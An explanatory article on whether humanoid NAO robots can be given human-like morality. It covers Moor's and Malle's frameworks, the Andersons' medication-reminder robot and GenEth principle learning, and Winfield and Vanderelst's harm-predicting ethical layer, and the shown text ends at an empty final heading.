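# Can humanoid robots such as NAO be given human-like morality? What machine ethics has achieved

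## The NAO robot and what human-like morality would require

Machine ethics is research on building machines that take moral considerations into account when choosing their actions. Researchers have run several of the field's best-known experiments on NAO, a programmable humanoid robot about 60 cm tall that the French company Aldebaran launched in 2008. Those experiments make concrete the old question of whether a humanoid robot can have anything like human morality.

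NAO robots can be given human-like morality up to a point. Researchers have programmed them to make narrow moral choices, such as whether to accept a patient's refusal of a medicine or alert a doctor. Whether that counts as morality depends on what morality requires. If it only requires acting on a moral principle in a situation the designers foresaw, some NAO robots qualify. A much more demanding standard would require a robot to know the norms of many different settings and explain its conduct to the people it affects. If morality requires consciousness and free will, nobody has shown that any robot qualifies.

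### The robot

The NAO6 model stands 57.4 cm tall and weighs 5.48 kg. The specification sheet, Aldebaran's *NAO 6*, lists two cameras in the front of the head, four microphones, two loudspeakers, an inertial unit for balance, four force sensors in each foot, and sonars that detect obstacles between 20 and 80 cm away. A battery charge lasts 60 minutes in active use and 90 in normal use. The robot has 25 degrees of freedom, or movements it can drive independently: two in the head, eleven in the legs and pelvis, and six in each arm and hand.

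NAO talks and listens through built-in software that handled nine languages in 2008 and 20 by the sixth version, according to *10 Years of Human-NAO Interaction Research*, a review of 288 studies by Amirova, Rakhymbayeva and colleagues (2021). It listens less well than it talks. *Happy Birthday Nao!*, the reviewers' summary on Robohub, says researchers preferred to use facial and gesture recognition because speech recognition was limited and the microphones were poor. Many researchers added depth cameras or tablets to detect what was happening around the robot.

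The onboard computer has a 1.91 GHz Atom processor and 4 GB of memory, far too little to run one of today's large language models (neural networks trained on large amounts of text to produce text). But the software never had to run entirely on the robot. *The NAO humanoid* (Gouaillier, Hugel and colleagues, 2008), the designers' account of the machine, describes an architecture in which functions such as vision and speech can run on another computer and reach the robot over a network.

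NAO is too weak for some of the physical work of a nurse. A single motor opens and closes all the fingers of each hand. Mellmann, Scheunemann and Stadie, in *Adaptive Grasping for a Small Humanoid Robot*, tested how much an early NAO could lift. The fingers on that version had no motors, so the experimenters replaced the hands with flat pads that contained force sensors. Squeezing with both arms, the robot picked up a 30 g paper cup without crushing it, but a full half-litre bottle of cola, at 400 to 500 g, took all the force its arms could apply. A robot of this strength might bring someone a pill box, but it could not steady a person who stumbles. NAO is also fragile. UAL Creative Computing Institute's *Using NAO V6* forbids placing it on table tops, stairs or thick carpet, because it can withstand a fall from its own height but no higher.

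Laboratories still bought NAO, largely because of its price. Gouaillier and colleagues put the price for laboratories at about 10,000 euros, when the full-sized Japanese HRP-2 cost 400,000 dollars and Fujitsu's small HOAP cost 50,000 dollars. Buyers could also rewrite almost all of the embedded software, including the operating system. RoboCup, the international robot football competition, chose NAO to replace Sony's robot dogs, and 16 teams received a simplified version in 2008. Researchers later praised the robot because it was easy to carry and set up and people liked its looks.

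These are sensible reasons to run an ethics experiment on a NAO, but they also mean that the robot sees and hears rather little of the situation it is supposed to judge. Science News Explores' *Teaching robots right from wrong* observes that programming the ethical choice can be easy compared with getting the robot to notice a danger.

### Who makes NAO now

Aldebaran no longer makes NAO. The company reportedly filed for bankruptcy in February 2025 and went into receivership in June. In July, Maxvision Technology, a Shenzhen firm specialising in biometric identification and smart transport, bought its core assets, including the rights to NAO and to Pepper, a larger robot on wheels. The Robot Report's *Maxvision buys core robot assets of Aldebaran, including Nao and Pepper* (2025) reports that Aldebaran says it sold about 20,000 NAO robots. Yicai Global's *China's Maxvision Plans Toy Robot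 Line* puts the price of the assets at 900,000 euros.

Heise online's *Pepper and Nao rescued* reported that universities had worried about the insolvency because many of them use the robots for teaching and research. Maxvision said it would manufacture in China and keep a subsidiary in France. That subsidiary, Maxtronics, has existed since 28 August 2025 and now handles NAO's development, sales and customer support. Its *NAO at IROS 2025*, about a robotics conference that October, announced that a successor, NAO7, had entered full development. The existing robots remain in service. For example, the RoboCup team Sabana Herons describes a standard, unmodified NAO V6 in its *Hardware Specification* (March 2026).

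### What machine ethics covers

Machine ethics concerns what a robot should take into account when the robot itself chooses among actions that matter morally. It is easy to confuse with the ethics of how people design, sell and use robots, usually called robot ethics. Robot ethics covers questions such as whether a care home may use a robot to save on staff, or whether a school may record what pupils tell one. The people in charge have to answer these questions, even if the robot is very simple. The two fields overlap in practice, because anyone who writes a moral principle into a robot is also making a design decision and can be held to account for it.

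Mitchell Waldrop coined the term "machine ethics" in a 1987 magazine article, and researchers first met to discuss how to implement the idea at a symposium in 2005. Writers still use the terminology inconsistently. The philosopher James Moor, whose classification many in the field use, wrote "robot ethics" when he meant machine ethics, and he counted software as a robot.

### Moor's four kinds of ethical robot

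Moor's 2009 paper *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* sorts machines by how ethics enters into what they do. An ethical impact agent is any machine whose actions have good or bad consequences for people, intended or not. His robot example is the mechanical camel jockey in Qatar, which does nothing but ride, yet reduced the exploitation of children as riders.

An implicit ethical agent has moral considerations built into its design, usually as safety features. Moor mentions cash machines and aircraft proximity alarms. A factory robot arm that stops when a person steps into its work cell would also qualify. A machine can also be an implicit unethical agent, such as a computer that a virus has configured to send spam.

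An explicit ethical agent represents ethical principles, applies them to a variety of situations, and can work out a reasonable resolution when they conflict. Moor's example was the robots in Isaac Asimov's stories, which consult three laws before they act. The NAO that reminds patients to take their medicine is a modest real-world candidate, because its program contains a principle for weighing a patient's wishes against the harm of a missed dose.

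A full ethical agent, in Moor's sense, makes ethical judgments and justifies them as a normal adult human does, and has consciousness, intentions and free will. The only robot examples come from fiction. In Asimov's story "Evidence", a candidate for mayor is so honourable that opponents accuse him of being a robot. Good conduct would not be enough for him to count as a full agent, because conduct alone does not establish that anyone is conscious or free.

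Whether a robot is an implicit or explicit ethical agent depends on its internal workings, so an onlooker may not be able to tell which it is. Suppose a NAO stops at the edge of a table. If a sensor reading simply triggers a halt, the robot is an implicit agent. If its program represents both the duty to obey an order and the risk of damage, and compares them, it is arguably an explicit one. Moor describes the difference as acting according to ethics versus acting from ethics. He proposed testing an explicit agent's competence by comparing its decisions with those of humans or by asking it to justify them, and he preferred the second test because humans disagree so often about the right answer. He also distinguished competence from authority. A robot might be able to decide what someone should eat for dinner, but the person might still rightly prefer to choose.

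Moor recommended that research aim for explicit agents, because he thought full agents were unlikely in the foreseeable future and merely implicit ones were too modest an aim. But the explicit class doesn't help much in comparing actual robots, since it includes both a program with one principle for one dilemma and Asimov's fictional robots.

### Malle's elements of moral competence

Bertram Malle, a psychologist at Brown University, makes finer distinctions. He divides moral competence, the set of abilities that moral conduct draws on, into five elements: a moral vocabulary, a system of norms, moral cognition and emotion, moral decision and action, and moral communication. A case from his Robohub essay *Teaching robots to behave ethically* (2015) helps to tell them apart. A cancer patient begs a robot nurse for more morphine, but the supervising doctor is not available to approve it.

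A moral vocabulary gives the robot the concepts and words it needs for the case, such as harm, permission and blame. Norms are shared rules about what one may, must or must not do in a given setting. On this ward, the norm of relieving pain conflicts with the norm of never raising a dose without approval. Moral cognition includes judging whether someone has broken a norm or is about to, how serious that is, and whether the person meant it. In humans, emotions such as guilt and indignation accompany these judgments. Decision and action follow, such as withholding the drug and calling another doctor. The last component is communication, since the robot may then owe the patient and staff an explanation, a justification or an apology.

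A robot can have some of these abilities without having others. For example, it might choose well but be unable to give a reason, or recite norms that have no effect on its movements.

Malle's essay focuses mostly on norms. He speculates that people know more norms than words in their native language. They also know when one norm overrides another, and that a punch is acceptable only in a few roles and situations. A robot would have to use cues in the room to identify which norms apply. It would also have to infer what the people there believe and want, an ability that psychologists call theory of mind. Malle expects this to be somewhat easier because robots will have narrow jobs. An elder-care robot can learn how to behave in a senior home without learning how to behave in a kindergarten. Moor thought the lack of common-sense knowledge was probably the most serious objection to ethical robots,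 but he similarly argued that they might do well enough in a limited setting.

Malle includes emotion in moral competence, but he also lists freedom from anger, envy and fear among the advantages robots would have over people. These views are compatible, but a robot without anger presumably also lacks sympathy, which helps people notice that someone is suffering. Moor proposed giving the robot a database of human needs and the behaviour that signals them, so that it could infer what it does not feel. Whether inference can replace feeling is part of the wider dispute about consciousness and responsibility in machines.

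### Getting ethics into a machine

Anyone who wants to give a robot moral principles needs a view of what makes an act right. Consequentialists judge an act by its outcomes. Duty ethicists judge it by whether it honours duties, such as keeping a promise, even when breaking one would turn out better. Virtue ethicists ask what a person of good character would do. Any of these views can guide a design, but engineers still have to work out how to put the principles into the program.

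People can write the rules themselves, which lets others read and dispute them before the robot acts. The difficulty is writing rules that cover every situation, and Asimov's laws are the standard illustration. Under these laws, a robot may not injure a human or allow one to come to harm through inaction; it must obey orders unless they conflict with that rule; and it must protect itself unless that conflicts with either of the first two. Moor points out that the law against harm, taken literally, could oblige robots to roam the world preventing accidents, or to obstruct any human plan that carries some risk. In Asimov's story "Runaround", a robot gets stuck in a loop between following an order and protecting itself. Science News Explores adds that the laws don't help a robot choose when two people are about to fall and it can save only one. They also wouldn't make it rescue a kitten, because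 the law against harm covers only humans.

Alternatively, designers can let a program learn from examples. Malle models his proposal on children, who notice regularities in what people do and then watch how others react when someone departs from them. From the severity of the reaction, children learn whether a norm is a strict rule or only a convenience. Adults have to demonstrate or explain some norms, because the forbidden behaviour never happens and children have nothing to observe. Robots will not grow up in a family, so Malle suggested showing them film and television, with people helping to categorise what they see. A program that learns can handle situations that no rule-writer thought of, but it can also pick up behaviour that its makers dislike, and a trained neural network is hard to inspect. Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky have therefore argued for decision trees, programs that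 reach an answer through a visible series of tests. Chris Santos-Lang has defended neural networks, arguing that the norms of any age must be free to change. Language models have since learned from examples on a far larger scale.

Mixed systems combine written rules with learning. In one common arrangement, people supply dilemmas and the action they judge right in each, and a learning program searches for a general principle that fits them. The robot then applies this principle as a fixed logical rule. Its makers can read and check the principle, but it can be no better than the examples and judgements behind it. In another arrangement, a learned system controls most behaviour, subject to a few written prohibitions. Michael and Susan Anderson, a computer scientist and a philosopher, used the first arrangement when they programmed their NAO to deal with patients who refuse their medicine.

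## The NAO robot that reminds patients to take medicine

In 2010 Michael and Susan Anderson programmed a NAO robot to apply an ethical principle when a patient refuses medicine. The robot could remind the patient again later, accept the refusal, or report it to an overseer. In their *Scientific American* article "Robot Be Good", the Andersons say that, to their knowledge, it was the first robot to rely on an ethical principle to determine its actions.

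While the Andersons were designing the software, a learning program derived the principle from cases that people had already judged, so the robot learned nothing from its patients.

### What the robot did

NAO could find the patient, walk over with the medicine, talk to them and, if necessary, e-mail the overseer. The overseer, usually a doctor, first had to enter some facts about the medicine. *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems* (Anderson and Anderson, 2015) lists them: the time of the dose, the most harm that could result from missing it, the number of hours before that harm would occur, the most good the medicine could do, and the number of hours before the patient would lose that benefit. For harm, the overseer chose a level such as none, some or considerable.

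The robot used these entries to score its possible actions on three duties: preventing the harm of a missed dose, securing the benefit of the medicine, and respecting the patient's autonomy, or right to decide for themselves. The Andersons assumed that the patient was a competent adult.

The scores changed with time. If a doctor entered that going without the medicine would cause considerable harm after six hours, the threat of harm would count for little in the first hour after a refusal and for much more by the fifth. The robot issued a reminder once reminding ranked above leaving the patient alone under its principle. It e-mailed the overseer only when the patient might come to harm or lose a considerable benefit. Respect for the patient's autonomy counted against both actions, because nagging a patient or reporting a refusal too soon can be disrespectful.

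### Duties that can override one another

The Andersons told the Great Bend Tribune that their first program used a different theory, utilitarianism. It followed Jeremy Bentham's view that the right action is the one likely to produce the greatest net good. They still cite utilitarianism in reply to people who say ethics can't be computed, since it is a serious theory that consists of adding and subtracting. But they think it leaves out things such as justice, and it can require sacrificing one person to benefit the majority.

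They turned instead to the Scottish philosopher David Ross, who held that people have several basic duties, including keeping promises, avoiding harm, doing good and acting justly. Each is a prima facie duty, which binds unless a weightier duty overrides it in a particular case. For example, someone should break a trivial promise if doing so would prevent serious harm. The theory suits the medicine problem because it covers both the consequences of an action, here harm and benefit, and respect for autonomy, which is not a consequence.

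Ross's theory doesn't include a rule for deciding which duty takes priority when duties conflict. Its defenders say the answer is intuitively obvious in particular cases, but that doesn't help someone programming a robot. The Andersons proposed collecting cases in which ethicists' intuitions agree and having a program find the rule behind them.

They first tried this in software, without a robot. *MedEthEx* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes an advisor for health care workers based on Tom Beauchamp and James Childress's standard principles of medical ethics. The principle that resulted later guided the NAO. But the researchers had fixed MedEthEx's duties and their scales in advance, which could have steered the result. They later wrote GenEth, a program that has to build the duties and scales from the cases. It produced a principle that gives the same answers for the medicine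 problem.

### How the program finds a principle

The program represents an action as a tuple, an ordered list of numbers. The numbers measure how far the action satisfies (positive) or violates (negative) the duties of harm prevention, benefit and autonomy, in that order. If a patient will come to harm without a medicine, notifying the overseer scores (1, 0, −1) because it prevents the harm but goes against the patient's wishes. Not notifying scores (−1, 0, 1).

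A case is the difference between two such tuples. Subtracting the second action's tuple from the first's gives (2, 0, −2), so notifying is two degrees better at preventing harm and two degrees worse for autonomy. Anderson and Anderson work through this case in *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*, but leave out the benefit column.

GenEth then uses inductive logic programming, a technique for learning logical rules from examples that people have marked true or false. It has to learn the relation "this action is ethically preferable to that one". Every case an ethicist has judged supplies a true example, and swapping the actions in that case supplies a false one. The program begins with a rule so loose that every action counts as preferable to every other. It then raises the minimum differences the rule requires, one degree at a time, until the rule accepts no false examples.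 If this also excludes a true example, the program adds an alternative clause to cover it. It stops when the rule accepts all the true examples and none of the false ones.

*GENETH*, an early account of the program by Anderson and Anderson, follows the dialogue with an ethicist that produced the medicine principle. The ethicist began with a patient who will come to harm, and judged that the robot should notify the overseer. Because the ethicist's reason was harm, the program set up a duty to minimise harm. Notifying satisfied this duty better than not notifying, by a difference of +2. With the two actions swapped, the difference was −2. At this stage the program only had to raise the minimum difference its principle accepted from −2 to −1 to separate the two cases.

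The program next prompted for a case with the opposite answer. The ethicist described a medicine that would make the patient slightly more comfortable, and judged that the robot should not notify. From this the program inferred a duty to minimise benefit. The ethicist rejected that duty, and the program replaced it with a duty to maximise benefit. But not notifying, the right action, then scored worse than notifying on the only duty in the case. The program doesn't allow this, so it prompted for another feature. The ethicist added respect for autonomy and scored the first case on it too.

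In the third case, the medicine would make debilitating symptoms vanish, and the ethicist judged that the robot should notify. On the scales used so far, this case had the same scores as that of the slightly more comfortable patient, for which the ethicist had given the opposite answer. The program flagged the contradiction, and the ethicist resolved it by widening the benefit scale to run from −2 to +2.

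### The principle and some worked cases

The resulting principle has three clauses. Δ stands for how much better notifying does than not notifying on a given duty. The robot should notify the overseer if:

- Δharm prevention is at least 1; or
- Δbenefit is at least 3; or
- Δharm prevention is at least −1, Δbenefit is at least −3 and Δautonomy is at least −1.

For the patient who will come to harm, the differences are (2, 0, −2). The first figure is above 1, which satisfies the first clause, so the robot should notify even though doing so goes against the patient's autonomy.

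For the patient who would only be a little more comfortable, the differences are (0, 2, −2). The benefit difference is 2 because notifying scores +1 and not notifying scores −1. The first clause fails because there is no harm to prevent, the second because the benefit difference is below 3, and the third because the autonomy difference is below −1, so the robot should accept the refusal. The answer would be the same if the benefit difference were only 1. For the patient with debilitating symptoms, the benefit difference is 4, which meets the second clause, so the robot should notify.

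The third clause in effect gives priority to autonomy as long as little harm or benefit is at stake. It applies when the program compares the actions in the other order and tests whether not notifying is preferable. For the slightly more comfortable patient, the differences are then (0, −2, 2), which meet all three conditions.

The principle doesn't settle every case. If notifying is only one degree better at preventing harm, the differences could be (1, 0, −2), and notifying satisfies the first clause. But comparing the actions in the other order gives (−1, 0, 2), and not notifying satisfies the third clause, so each action counts as preferable to the other. In the three cases that shaped the principle, the difference in harm prevention was either 2 or 0, so they don't establish where between those values the line should fall. The Andersons describe the program's verdicts on untested cases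 as provisional, and an ethicist could settle this one by judging another case.

Giving each duty a fixed weight and adding up the results would also work for these three cases, with weights of 1.5 for harm, 0.75 for benefit and 1 for autonomy. However, Anderson and Anderson (2014) say in *GenEth* that they had earlier proved formally that fixed weights cannot capture how the duties relate in general. They also wanted rules that people could read. If the robot notifies a doctor, its makers can explain why by citing the clause responsible and the judged cases behind it. They rejected support vector machines, a statistical method of classification, because people can get almost no explanation from the resulting models. They also considered decision trees, but the rule they extracted from one was less clear and covered fewer new cases.

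### The version with seven duties

The 2010 article also described a hypothetical, more capable robot called EthEl, short for "ethical elder care robot", that would work in an assisted-living facility. It would charge its batteries, offer to fetch drinks, carry messages, and interrupt its rounds to find a nurse if a resident was in distress. At each point it would take the action its principle ranked highest.

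The Andersons and Vincent Berenz, a roboticist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Germany, later built a NAO that partly does this. It has six possible actions: charging, reminding, engaging with the patient, warning a patient who refuses, notifying the overseer, and looking for something useful to do. It scores each action on seven duties, which are the original three plus honouring its commitments, staying ready for use, not leaving the patient without interaction, and not letting the patient stay immobile for long.

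In *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems*, Anderson, Anderson and Berenz show how the robot uses what it detects to choose an action. It tracks ten conditions, such as a low battery, medicine being due, a refusal or an ignored warning. These conditions determine how each action scores on each duty. The robot then uses the learned principle to compare the actions in pairs and rank them, and carries out the highest-ranked one. In their example, reminding ranks first. The table gives the scores for four duties and omits the other three, on which every action scored zero.

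| Action | Honour commitments | Stay ready | Do good | Respect autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remind | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Charge | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Look for a task | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Engage | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Warn | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Notify | −1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |

Reminding and charging have reversed scores on the first two duties and equal scores on the rest. Since reminding is the preferred action, the principle must rank keeping a commitment above saving the battery, at least at these levels. Similarly, a commitment outweighs the good the robot might do by finding another task.

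The robot sorts its possible actions about ten times a second, so it can switch actions when the situation changes. Because it ranks everything it might do, even charging becomes an ethical choice. According to the Great Bend Tribune, Michael Anderson reasons that a robot that wastes its battery may be unable to help someone later.

*A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2018) describes a simulated robot and a real one that both work this way. It appeared online in October 2018 and in the printed *Proceedings of the IEEE*, an engineering journal, in 2019.

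### The Ethical Turing Test

The Andersons devised an Ethical Turing Test to check the principles that GenEth produces. Alan Turing's original test was meant to let people call a machine intelligent without first agreeing on what intelligence is, and the Andersons wanted a way to call a machine ethical without first agreeing on what "ethical" means. In their test, an ethicist and the machine answer the same dilemmas, and the machine passes if enough of its answers match the ethicist's.

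They wrote 28 multiple-choice questions and gave them to five ethicists, one of whom worked on the project. The questions covered four domains: reminding patients to take medicine, deciding whether to press a patient who has refused treatment, search and rescue, and deciding whether a car should take over from its driver. Of the 140 answers, 123 (88%) agreed with the program's. The project's own ethicist agreed every time. Two of the others disagreed on three questions each, another on four, and the last on seven. A majority agreed with the program on every question.

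The result is less impressive than it looks. About 60% of the questions were cases from which the program had learned its principles. It adjusts a principle until it fits every training case, so its answers to these questions were bound to match its training. An outside ethicist's answers to them show whether they agree with the judgements that went into the program. Only about 11 questions tested how well the principles handle new situations. Without the project's own ethicist, overall agreement falls to 95 of 112 answers, or 85%. Guessing would have matched about half the time, since each dilemma in GenEth has two possible actions.

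Still, outside ethicists mostly shared the project's judgements, which is useful to know because the method depends on such agreement. The Andersons believe that rewording the questions to bring out the ethical features would increase agreement. That may be true, but it would also make the questions more like the program's own description of the case and less like a patient's actual refusal, in which the ethical features aren't labelled.

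This test compared written answers and did not involve NAO, so the evidence about the principles is separate from the evidence about the robot. The use of human judges as the standard for machines is also disputed. The 2010 robot was a prototype. It showed that a readable principle can control what a machine does around a patient, but not that patients were better off or that the robot could recognise a moral problem its designers had not described to it.

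### Whose judgement the robot applies

One objection is that people disagree about ethics, so a robot guided by a consensus of ethicists imposes one group's views on everyone else. The Andersons reply that people exaggerate the disagreement. In their view, hard cases get the attention, while ethicists agree about many ordinary ones. They add that a robot needs principles only for its own narrow job, and that people are more likely to agree on how machines should treat them than on how they should treat each other. The Andersons think a machine should not make decisions on which ethicists disagree.

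Susan Anderson would consult ethicists rather than the general public. She told the Great Bend Tribune that ethicists have more experience and are better judges, and that ordinary people have "a pretty bad record" in how they behave. The couple's approach conflicts with that of projects such as the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Moral Machine, which asked internet users how a self-driving car should behave in an unavoidable fatal crash.

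The rule against acting without consensus is a sensible safeguard, but somebody has to determine whether a consensus exists, and five ethicists are a small sample. They disagreed most about whether a health worker should try again to change the mind of a patient who has refused treatment. The Andersons point out that nobody is likely to leave such a sensitive question to a machine. However, their NAO faces a very similar question when it must decide whether to accept a patient's refusal. Agreement about the medicine robot may depend on how little is usually at stake when it acts.

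### Who sets the numbers

The principle compares numbers that somebody has to choose, and the Andersons' story about EthEl shows how much those choices matter. A resident who is busy talking says he will take his medicine later. The medicine is meant to make him more comfortable, so EthEl accepts the delay. By the second reminder, a doctor has indicated that the resident will soon be in a lot of pain without it. When the resident ignores this reminder, EthEl tells a nurse. Losing some comfort and being in pain are not very different, and one can gradually turn into the other. But the principle counts the first as a small missed benefit and the second as harm, so the robot accepts one refusal and reports the other. The doctor has therefore made much of the moral judgement in advance, by deciding how to describe the drug.

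In Anderson and Anderson's account of GenEth, the principle states how the ethically relevant features relate to each other, while other parts of the system should work out how time and probability affect each feature's value. This is reasonable as engineering, and doctors make similar estimates whenever they prescribe. But the doctor makes the five entries before the patient refuses, and they have no place for her reason. She may say no because the last dose made her sick, or because a nurse has already given her the pill, and the reason could change what the robot ought to do.

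They also leave out the patient's state of mind, since the Andersons assume a competent adult. Many people in elder care have dementia, and how far carers may override someone's wishes depends on facts about that person. *The Rights and Wrongs of Robot Care* (2012) gives the example of an elderly person who opens a drawer full of sharp knives. A carer would be wrong to leap up and restrain this person unless the person had been diagnosed with severe suicidal tendencies.

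GenEth can take in new facts of this kind. The Andersons gave it the case of a patient who stands to gain only a small benefit and doesn't respond to the robot. The ethicist judged that the robot should notify the overseer. But the case had the same numbers as that of a patient who openly refused, where the robot should not notify the overseer. The program reported the contradiction, and the ethicist resolved it by adding a duty to maximise interaction. The method can therefore be extended to cover what it missed, as long as a person notices the omission and supplies a case that exposes it. A robot on a ward would have no sign that its list of duties was incomplete.

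### How far the method can grow

The Andersons acknowledge that the 2010 robot could choose among only a few options. They say a full EthEl would need a more complicated principle but the same general approach. The later NAO gives this claim some support, since it chooses among six actions with the same kind of rule. They also stress that ranking all its actions can give a robot an ethical reason to go and help someone, which a list of prohibitions cannot do.

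Adding duties is difficult because it creates more possible conflicts. Three duties can conflict in three pairs and seven in 21, not counting cases that involve more than two duties or different degrees of each. Ethicists have to judge enough cases to show how to resolve these conflicts, and they have to agree. This is manageable for a robot with one job, but it would be much harder for one that has to deal with families, staff and several patients who all want something at the same time.

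No manufacturer, hospital or care home appears to have put a principle of this kind into a care robot in everyday use. The Andersons' machines have remained research robots. Others continue to propose similar schemes. Bioethics Today's *The Promises and Challenges for Ethical Carebots* recommends transparent functions that specify what a care robot should count as a correct course of action. It suggests the Agent-Deed-Consequence model, which bases moral judgements on the agent's character, the act and its results. Like the Andersons' principle, such a model would still depend on someone describing the situation correctly.

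## A NAO robot that predicts harm before it acts

The Andersons' robot relied on a doctor to say what would happen if a patient missed a dose. Alan Winfield, a roboticist at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory in England, has built robots that predict the consequences of their own actions by simulating them. He and his colleagues tried this with small wheeled robots in 2014 and then with NAO. They took a principle as given and looked for a way to make a robot act on it, whereas the Andersons were looking for the right principle.

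### The robot and the hole

*Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) begins with an imaginary scene in which a robot and a human are both heading for a hole in the ground. The robot has four possible moves, and the researchers rate the outcome of each for the robot and for the human, from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal).

| Robot's move | Danger to robot | Danger to human | What happens |
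|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | Human falls into the hole |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall into the hole |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | Robot collides with the human |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | Human falls into the hole |

If the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, Winfield's robot picks an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise it picks the action with the least dangerous outcome for the human. In this scene it would turn right and bump into her, because a slow collision is less dangerous than a fall. A robot designed to protect only itself would stand still or turn left.

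Winfield calls the software that makes these predictions a consequence engine. It contains a simulation of the robot and its surroundings, including anyone else who is moving about. The engine runs alongside the robot's ordinary controller, tests each possible action in the simulation, and passes its scores to the controller. The controller would work normally without the engine.

For the real test, the researchers used small wheeled robots called e-pucks in an arena measuring 2.2 by 1.8 m. The hole was a 60 cm square that existed only in software. One e-puck had the consequence engine. Another, the proxy human, played the part of a person. It drove straight towards the hole, which it could not detect, and steered around any obstacle it met. Every half second the engine simulated about 30 possible moves, each up to ten seconds ahead. This was too much for the e-puck's onboard computer, so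 the simulation ran on a laptop.

With one proxy human, the robot succeeded in every run. It set off towards its goal, then turned aside to block the proxy human's path when the engine predicted a fall. The proxy human's obstacle avoidance then sent it in another direction, and the robot carried on to its goal.

The researchers then added a second proxy human at the same distance from the hole. Winfield reports 33 runs in *Experiments designing an ethical robot* (Robohub, 2014). The robot saved one proxy human in 16 runs, both in three, and neither in 14, even though there was time to save one. When he studied the videos, he saw that the robot sometimes dithered, starting towards one proxy human, turning towards the other almost immediately, and losing too much time to reach either. The engine recalculated from scratch every half second, so nothing committed the robot to a rescue it had begun.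 Its successes owed a lot to chance, because no two runs started in exactly the same way and the engine sometimes detected danger to one proxy human slightly earlier.

Winfield and colleagues had deliberately left out a rule for choosing between the two, because they thought ethicists rather than engineers should decide on one. That is reasonable for the question of whom to save, but the 14 complete failures happened because the robot did not finish a rescue once it had started. The researchers could have made it do so without taking a controversial position, since almost any ethical theory prefers saving one person to saving nobody.

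### The ethical layer

Winfield and Dieter Vanderelst, a colleague at Bristol, developed the idea further on NAO. *An architecture for ethical robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2016) describes their design, in which software called the ethical layer checks the robot's possible actions. A generation module lists actions the robot could take. A prediction module works out how each would end for the robot and any people nearby. An evaluation module scores these outcomes against ethical rules and, if necessary, overrides the controller to block or enforce an action.

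They could have spread these functions throughout the robot's software, which is probably closer to how human brains work. They preferred a separate layer because engineers could add it to many kinds of robot and inspect it on its own. It could also check each action just before the robot carried it out.

The design also includes an interpretation module, which would turn the scores into an explanation that an untrained person could understand. For example, the robot might tell someone that it had stopped her from entering a room because the room was dangerous. Vanderelst and Winfield did not build this module for the experiments, so the layer produced detailed reports for the researchers, but the robot could not explain its actions to anyone in the arena.

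They tested the layer with two NAOs. The blue one had the ethical layer, and the red one stood in for a human. Two small tables marked locations A and B, and the experimenters could designate either as dangerous. About once a second, the blue robot used the direction of the red robot's head to infer which table it was walking to. It then considered up to five places to go: the two tables and three points along the red robot's expected path. This was far fewer than the e-puck considered, and *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) describes the change as a move from evaluating every action on a grid to sampling a few.

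The layer predicted outcomes by extending both robots' paths in straight lines at their estimated speeds. If the paths came within half a metre of each other, it predicted that both robots would stop there, because both had software to prevent collisions. The blue robot could therefore protect the red one by standing in its way.

### Asimov's laws as a scoring rule

For the demonstration, Vanderelst and Winfield chose Asimov's three laws, which put keeping humans from harm first, obeying them second and the robot's own safety third. The researchers did not expect these laws to suit many practical applications, if any. But unlike a general theory such as utilitarianism, the laws at least apply specifically to robots and how they treat people.

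The layer gave the robot and the proxy human separate safety scores for each possible action. The scores ran from almost 0 for ending up at the dangerous table to almost 1 for ending up well away from it. The proxy human counted as in danger if its score was 0.75 or less, which corresponds to a predicted final position within about 36 cm of the table.

The laws determined how the layer combined the scores. If the proxy human had given no order and was not in danger, the layer added the two scores, so the robot's own safety counted. In every other case, it used only the proxy human's score. It intervened if the best action scored more than 0.2 above the worst.

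Vanderelst and Winfield ran four experiments of five trials each. They used the same code throughout and changed only the robots' goals, the orders and the location of the danger.

In the experiment on self-preservation, the blue robot started toward table B, which was dangerous, while the red robot stood still and gave no order. The layer overrode the goal and sent the blue robot to table A.

The obedience experiment was the same except that the red robot said "Go to location B". The blue robot's speech recognition picked up the command, and it went to B despite the danger. The order removed the blue robot's own safety from the calculation, and the red robot was equally safe whatever happened, so every action had the same score and the layer did not intervene. The journal version, *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition* (Vanderelst and Winfield,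 2017), treats obedience more directly by giving an action a point for carrying out an order and subtracting one for disregarding it, unless a human is in danger.

In the experiment on human safety, the red robot walked towards A, which was now dangerous, while the blue robot headed for B. The blue robot changed course, stopped the red one and then continued to B. To stop the red robot, it had to go closer to the dangerous table than the red robot did, so it put human safety before its own.

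In the last experiment, the red robot ordered the blue one to go to B and then walked towards the danger at A. The blue robot stopped the red robot before going to B. When the experimenters made A safe and B dangerous, the blue robot went straight to B. It therefore delayed obeying only when it had to protect the proxy human.

The robot behaved as the laws require in all four situations. But the experimenters designed each situation to test a ranking they had already written into the code, so success mainly confirmed that the program worked.

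### What happened with two people in danger

In a further test, Vanderelst and Winfield added a second proxy human and sent the two towards different tables, both dangerous. The robot went to the slower proxy, which was further from danger, whereas a sensible rescuer would stop the one closest to danger and then try to reach the other. When the researchers swapped the proxies' speeds, the robot again went to the slower one.

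The researchers had not foreseen this, and they accept that people could regard it as unethical. The layer selected the single action with the best predicted outcome and could not plan one rescue followed by another. Stopping the slower robot presumably scored higher because that robot would end up further from its table. The scoring rule looks harmless as written and does not refer to speed.

Dithering also reappeared on NAO. *Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind* (Winfield, 2018), a review of the Bristol work, reports five trials with two proxy humans. In three, the robot first moved towards one and then switched to the other. Winfield calls the robot "pathologically indecisive". The 2017 version of the layer partly remedies indecision by enforcing an action only if it beats the next best by at least 0.2, which prevents switching between actions with nearly equal scores.

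Vanderelst and Winfield think the solution to unexpected behaviour is formal verification, which checks a program mathematically in every case covered by a model. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield had already applied it to a version of the consequence engine in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015).

### The shell game

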